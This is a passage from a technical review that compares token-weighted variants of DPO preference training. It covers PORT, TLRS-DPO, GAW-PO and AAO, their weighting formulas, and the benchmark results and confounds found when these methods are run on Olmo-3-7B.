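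In other ablations on the same model, weighting by reward size alone improved on uniform weights, but weighting by the simple ratio of reward to entropy did not consistently beat using either one alone. The method adds only about 7% to DPO's training time.

### Flipped labels and risky tokens

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, aim to make training robust to wrong or ambiguous preference labels. They derive an upper bound on the error that flipped labels cause in the gradient. The weights that minimize it decrease with the probability of a flip and with the size of a token's gradient. Neither quantity is cheap to obtain, so PORT uses the ranks of token probabilities within a training batch:

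$$w_t = \gamma \exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big)$$

$F_{w,t}$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch with a lower probability than the chosen token at position $t$, and $F_{l,t}$ is the same fraction for the rejected token. If the rejected token ranks much higher than the chosen one, PORT treats the label as possibly wrong and reduces the weight of both tokens. It detaches the weights, so no gradient flows through them. Like TBPO, PORT compares tokens at the same position, even when the responses are worded differently.

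With the published settings of $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the weights can only vary between 1.11 and 2.02. They center on about 1.5, so PORT also acts like DPO with a 50% larger beta. A run with every weight set to 1.5 would separate the effect of the larger beta from the effect of weighting tokens differently.

With 30% of the labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating preference training, LLaMA2-7B had a win rate of 67.6% with PORT and 56.8% with DPO. On dialogues about harmlessness, raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% reduced the share of safe answers from 0.45 to 0.38 with DPO, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 with PORT.

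TLRS-DPO targets tokens in rejected responses that the policy has made much more likely than the reference model does. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, call these tokens risky and add a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda \alpha_k}{|\Omega|} \sum_{t \in \Omega} g\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

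The function $g$ turns the log-ratio into a nonnegative risk score, using a ReLU or a smooth version of it. The set $\Omega$ contains the tokens whose scores are well above the response's median. The factor $\alpha_k$ grows during training, so the policy learns broad preferences before the penalty becomes strong. The penalty lowers these tokens' probabilities because gradient flows through their risk scores. Unlike DPO's own gradient, the penalty's gradient doesn't shrink as the pair's margin grows.

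The ReLU can make the selection fail. If the policy has lowered the probability of more than half of the rejected tokens, the median score and the typical distance from it are both zero, so the threshold is zero and every token passes. Only the tokens with positive log-ratios receive gradient, but the penalty is divided by $|\Omega|$, which now counts every token in the response.

Ji and Wan report that their method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 62.8% with DPO to 73.4%, and GSM8K accuracy from 58.3% to 67.5%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by 2.9 points with their method and 8.7 with DPO. In the ablations, DPO scored 72.4% on a "representative subset" of GSM8K, so that subset was evidently much easier than the full test.

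### Whether the weights reinforce mistakes

A policy can disagree with a label by making a chosen token less likely or a rejected token more likely. DPO pushes against both changes. Weighting can make that correction stronger or weaker:

| Method | Response to a disagreement with the label | Effect on the correction |
|---|---|---|
| SparsePO | The loss favors a smaller mask value | Weaker |
| TI-DPO | No direct response | Unclear |
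| Se-DPO, simple ratio | A larger reward size increases the weight | Stronger |
| PORT | The weight falls | Weaker |
| TLRS-DPO | The penalty rises on rejected tokens only | Stronger for rejected tokens |

PORT can't distinguish a wrong label, where weakening the correction helps, from a wrong policy, where it does harm. In the *Frankenstein* example, if the policy strongly prefers "1828" to "1818" and the two dates occupy the same position, PORT reduces the weight where the policy would learn most from a correct label.

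Zhu and colleagues compared PORT with DPO by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 128 pairs for 30 steps. They divided the pairs by how clearly the initial policy already separated the chosen response from the rejected one. The loss fell almost identically in both groups under DPO, but under PORT it fell much faster for the well-separated pairs. A reward model agreed with the labels on 82.8% of the well-separated pairs and 59.4% of the others, so the slower group probably contained more doubtful labels, but it also contained the comparisons that the policy had yet to learn.

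Some mistakes agree with the label, so none of these methods can use it to detect them. Suppose a chosen response contains a correct date and a line break, and only the date matters to the judge. After the warmup, the token rewards happen to be 0.01 for the date and 0.02 for the line break. If uniform weights then add 0.10 to each, the rewards become 0.11 and 0.12, and the early difference hardly matters. Detached weights proportional to reward size instead split the same total increase two to one in favor of the line break. The rewards become about 0.08 and 0.15, so the line break keeps twice the date's credit. If gradient also flows through the weights, the line break starts with seven times the date's coefficient, and its lead grows.

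Other pairs can correct this if line breaks are equally common in rejected responses, where their large reward also gives them a large weight. If line breaks are more common in chosen responses, weights based on reward size amplify the misleading pattern that plain DPO would learn.

*Se-DPO* reports that, at the end of training, the weights of its most heavily weighted tokens had almost no rank correlation with the variance of those tokens' rewards across the final checkpoints. This is evidence that the weights don't amplify random noise, but they could still amplify a stable error, such as a false preference for line breaks. Researchers could test for this by inserting a harmless phrase into only the chosen responses during the first tenth of training, then into chosen and rejected responses equally often. If the phrase kept its reward longer under Se-DPO than under plain DPO, the weights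 would be prolonging an early mistake.

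## Gradient-aligned weights and a comparison on one setup

A training step that lowers the probability of a rejected token can also lower the probability of the chosen response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) estimates this side effect for every rejected token before training starts, then weakens the penalty on the tokens where it is largest. The paper also compares its method with DPO and six other methods, including other token-weighting methods, all trained from the same model on the same preference pairs.

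### A score for each rejected token

The inner product behind likelihood displacement is a sum with one term for each rejected token, and GAW-PO bases each token's score on its own term. The gradient of a rejected token's log-probability is $g_t^-$, and $g^+_{\text{pair}}$ is a direction that represents the chosen response in the same pair. Lowering the token's probability would tend to make the chosen response less likely if $\langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{pair}} \rangle$ is positive, and more likely if it is negative.

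The chosen direction is a rescaled version of the ordinary gradient:

$$g^+_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i \in y_w} \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{2(1-p_i)}$$

The divisor is the norm of the token's logit gradient. Without it, the few chosen tokens to which the model assigns low probability would dominate the sum. GAW-PO does not divide the rejected tokens' scores by this norm, so a rejected token to which the model assigns high probability usually has a score near zero.

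A second inner product compares the rejected token with $g^+_{\text{global}}$, the average chosen direction over all the pairs. The score is the larger of the two:

$$s_t = \max\left(\langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{pair}} \rangle,\; \langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{global}} \rangle\right)$$

A rejected token therefore gets a weaker penalty if lowering its probability would harm either the paired chosen response or chosen responses in general. The paired direction gave the larger value for 79% of rejected tokens.

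Computing a separate gradient for each token over all 7 billion parameters would take too much compute. Dutulescu and colleagues instead attach a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of additional weights, to every linear layer and compute gradients only for its roughly 160 million parameters. They build the adapter from the largest singular components of each weight matrix. They use the adapter only to compute these gradients, and the later training run updates the full model.

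They also avoid storing the token gradients by using forward-mode differentiation, which computes how fast each token's log-probability would change if the parameters moved in a given direction. That rate is the inner product of the token's gradient and the direction. One pass scores every token in a response for one direction.

Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. Later runs on the same pairs can reuse them, but a single GAW-PO run takes about 2.6 times as much GPU time as plain DPO. The weights describe the model before preference training and stay fixed as it changes. Dutulescu and colleagues do not establish how closely the probe's inner products match those of the full model.

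### Weights between 0.27 and 0.73

GAW-PO divides each score by the largest absolute score in the response, then applies a sigmoid:

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The divided scores lie between −1 and 1, so the weights on rejected tokens lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Every chosen token keeps its DPO weight of one. The rejected-token weights averaged 0.489 in the experiments, so GAW-PO roughly halves the total penalty on rejected tokens, in addition to shifting the remaining penalty between them.

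The earlier example of gradient entanglement shows how much the first change can do by itself. The chosen gradient had a squared norm of 4, and its inner product with the rejected gradient was 5. Suppose three rejected tokens contribute 6, 1 and −2 to that inner product. Ignoring the rescaling and the global direction, the chosen log-probability changes as follows, in units of $\eta c$:

| Weights on the rejected tokens | Change in the chosen log-probability |
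|---|---|
| DPO: 1, 1, 1 | −1.0 |
| Uniform, same mean as GAW-PO: 0.44, 0.44, 0.44 | +1.8 |
| GAW-PO: 0.27, 0.46, 0.58 | +3.1 |

More than two thirds of the improvement comes from the smaller average weight.

Because only the rejected response's gradient is weakened, the gradients on a shared opening no longer cancel. If a shared token has a weight of 0.4 in the rejected response, the update raises its probability with a net coefficient of $0.6c$, compared with zero in plain DPO. In this respect, GAW-PO resembles DPO with an added fine-tuning loss on the chosen response.

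The scores are also an imperfect guide to errors. The *Frankenstein* pair with identical wording up to the year shows this when we consider only the output layer at that position. If the model splits its probability evenly between "1818" and "1828", their gradients oppose each other and "1828" gets a weight above 0.5. But if the model strongly favors some third token, the inner product of the two dates' gradients is positive, as in the earlier output-layer example, and the false date gets one of the weaker penalties.

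Dutulescu and colleagues show the weights for three rejected responses, and the weights look sensible. One prompt asks for a JSON array and no other text, and the marker that opens a code block gets a high weight because it breaks that instruction. The same marker gets a low weight in another response, whose prompt has no such instruction. Three examples are too few to establish how often the weights fall on errors.

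### AAO reduces the weight of shared words

One of the competing methods addresses the same conflict by comparing words. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, or AAO, compare the input embedding of each token with those of all the tokens in the other response. The closest match gives a similarity $S$, normalized to lie between 0 and 1. Two thresholds, $a$ and $b$, then determine the weight:

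$$w_t = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a \\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S \le a \\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b \end{cases}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, a word that appears in both responses has a weight of 0, and a token with a similarity of 0.7 has a weight of 0.09. Oddly, a token with a similarity of 0.2 has a weight of 1.2, which is higher than the weight of 1 for a token with nothing similar in the other response.

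Input embeddings ignore context, so a wrong "2" in a calculation loses its penalty if a correct "2" occurs anywhere in the chosen response, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out. The published normalization divides each token's highest similarity by itself, which would give every token a similarity of 1, so the code must do something slightly different.

AAO learns the thresholds with a small network and two additional losses. One of them decreases as the probability of the chosen response increases. If its gradient reaches the policy, AAO also fine-tunes on the chosen text, so it differs from DPO in more than its token weights.

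### Eight methods on Olmo 3

Every method in the comparison starts from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, which Ai2 had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. Dutulescu and colleagues filtered Ai2's own preference data to English, single-turn pairs of limited length, which left about 209,000. They trained a model with each method for one epoch and tested it on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning, code and question answering. The scores are averages over three runs with different seeds. BigBench-Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

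| Method | Average of 11 | BBH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 31.47 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 33.26 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 34.08 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 31.55 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 30.88 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 29.76 |

The three methods without token weights (IPO, KTO and SimPO) averaged between 40.29 and 40.66. Of the earlier token-weighting methods, only TIS-DPO, which takes its weights from two contrasting models, beat DPO.

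GAW-PO had the best score on eight of the 11 benchmarks. Its gains over DPO on BBH and LiveCodeBench add up to 7.78 points, about 73% of its net gain across all 11. On GPQA, it scored 3.5 points below DPO and also scored below the starting model.

If scores on different benchmarks vary independently, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.18 for the difference between the averages of GAW-PO and DPO. GAW-PO's lead of 0.97 is more than five times that standard error, while TIS-DPO's lead of 0.32 is only about one and a half times its own.

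These standard deviations may measure only the noise in testing. The starting model's scores also varied over its three runs, although its parameters never changed. Ettinger and colleagues sample answers at a temperature of 0.6 in the Olmo 3 tests, so the same model can give different answers each time. If the three runs of each method were three tests of one trained model, the standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

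### An unequal learning rate and a weak baseline

GAW-PO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while DPO and most of the other methods used $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The optimizer, a version of AdamW, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a fivefold difference in learning rate has a large effect whatever the token weights are. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the higher learning rate.

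The scores suggest that DPO barely changed the model. It raised the MATH score from 67.70 to 68.69, whereas Ai2's DPO stage had raised it from 65.1 to 79.6. The data and tests were not identical, but a gap this large suggests the settings were responsible. Dutulescu and colleagues used the plain loss with a beta of 0.1. For a 500-token response, that is ten times Ai2's beta, which was 5 with length normalization and so equivalent to 0.01.

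Other papers that train Olmo models stay closer to Ai2's settings. *WildTrace* (2026) uses a beta of 5 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ on the same starting model and preference data. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses a beta of 5 with division by length, on the older Olmo 2.

### The beta sweep

Dutulescu and colleagues compared DPO and GAW-PO at seven values of beta from 0.2 down to 0.002, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for both. They report that the two methods behaved similarly at high values of beta, so some or all of GAW-PO's lead in the main comparison may come from its learning rate. DPO did best at a beta of about 0.02, which corresponds to Ai2's setting for a response of 250 tokens. Below that it deteriorated sharply, and at 0.002 it lost almost all of its performance. GAW-PO kept improving as beta fell and reached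 its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's best result in the sweep.

The small beta helps explain the collapse. With a beta of 0.002, a rejected response can lose 200 in log-probability and add only 0.4 to the margin, which leaves the pair's coefficient at 80% of its starting value. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of rejected text for almost the entire run, and because the parameters are shared, the probability of good text also falls somewhat.

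Halving the weight on the rejected response makes the chosen response influence the update about twice as much as the rejected one, which should protect the model regardless of which tokens get the higher weights. Two controls at a beta of 0.002 tested this. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1, which gives nearly the same average. A variant of GAW-PO replaced the global average direction with the averages of two clusters of chosen responses.

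| Weights on the rejected tokens | Average of 11 | HumanEval+ | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| GAW-PO with two clusters | 46.60 | 63.01 | 44.96 |
| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |

The uniform weights prevented most of the collapse. Though they don't distinguish between tokens, their average of 45.73 is also higher than that of any method in the main comparison, including GAW-PO at a beta of 0.1.

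GAW-PO's weights added another 2.09 points, which is the paper's best evidence that their placement matters. But more than half of the difference comes from HumanEval+, a coding test on which the model trained with uniform weights scored below the starting model's 68.84. The lead averages 1.0 point on the other ten benchmarks and disappears on the four maths tests.

HumanEval+ scores seem unusually sensitive to small changes in the method. Using two clusters lowered the score by 12 points but barely changed the average of the other tests. With four or eight clusters, the score was about 75.6, as high as the original. Such a large change could occur if the model formats its answers in a way that stops the scoring program from finding the code, but Dutulescu and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

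The random control isn't a perfect match either, because its weights vary over a wider range than GAW-PO's. Shuffling GAW-PO's weights within each response would keep their average and spread.

An ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response might also stabilize DPO. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained the same Olmo model, among others, on groups of good and bad responses and found that this loss was crucial for preventing collapse. Their lowest beta was 2 with division by length, which is 0.004 per token for a 500-token response and close to the range in which plain DPO failed. Adding the fine-tuning loss to DPO at a beta of 0.002 would show whether the gradient scores are worth computing.

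Imitation of the chosen responses is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A large Qwen model wrote many of them, and Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on that Qwen model's reasoning text made Olmo 3 Think worse. However, Olmo 3 Think is a different Olmo model from the one used here. Training this one on the chosen responses alone would settle the question.

### Why the original gains were larger

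Two of the methods had shown much larger gains over DPO in their own papers:

| Method | Gain over DPO in its own paper | Gain over DPO on Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DPO | 4.6 points, averaged over three models and six benchmarks | −0.11 |
| AAO, Llama-3.1-8B base | 5.9 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, 15.0 on Arena-Hard | −0.50 |

Part of the difference may come from the versions tested. Dutulescu and colleagues ran TI-DPO without its triplet loss, which accounted for 2.4 points in the original ablation. They also fixed AAO's thresholds instead of learning them, so they did not use the losses that train the threshold network. The Olmo 3 comparison therefore tests the token weights more than the complete methods.

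The tests also measure different things. AAO's largest gains were on tests where language models judged open-ended answers, while the Olmo 3 comparison uses questions with checkable answers. A method could improve the style or completeness of answers without changing maths scores. This difference is a weaker explanation for TI-DPO, whose original tests included maths and code.

Judges that favor long answers can also reward changes that have nothing to do with credit assignment. Li and colleagues tested a version of DPO with random token weights. On the Llama base model, it raised the plain AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.30 to 33.97 but lowered the length-controlled rate from 22.45 to 19.07. AAO raised both rates, to 40.23 and 28.36 respectively. These are single values without error bars, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

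Tuning matters at least as much. DPO peaks near a beta of 0.02 on Olmo 3, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that it does better with 0.01 than with 0.1. Token weights can therefore beat a baseline fixed at 0.1 just by acting like a smaller beta or a higher learning rate. To isolate the effect of where the weights are placed, researchers would have to tune beta and the learning rate for plain DPO and for a uniform version of each weighting scheme.

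### Comparisons by competitors and outsiders

The Olmo 3 comparison is not independent, because the people who ran it also designed the winning method. They took the competitors' settings mostly from the original papers and swept beta only for DPO and GAW-PO. If another token-weighting method also does best at a much lower beta, as GAW-PO does, the comparison would have missed it.

TIS-DPO is the only weighting method that several competing groups have rerun. It beat DPO by 0.32 points on Olmo 3, and by similarly small margins in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' tests, it led on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. The designers of these newer methods had no reason to favor an older one, so the consistent direction is some evidence of a small real gain. The gain may not come from the token weights, because the Olmo 3 version of TIS-DPO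 also includes the KL terms of TDPO.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is a larger study whose author has no competing loss function, but it covers only methods that don't weight tokens. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and tested the results on GSM8K. No alternative was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. But the standard deviation was about 2.3 points, so an alternative would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant, and a one-point gain like GAW-PO's would have been too small to detect.

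Two other results from that study are relevant to the Olmo 3 comparison. SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but 2 points above it in a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another. Li also found that changing the random seed had not changed the order of the training data, so supposedly separate DPO runs had produced identical models, all scoring 51.18%.

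GAW-PO appeared in October 2026 and has no known independent replication. Dutulescu and colleagues tested it on one model with one preference dataset, and their tests included no open-ended questions or multi-turn conversations.
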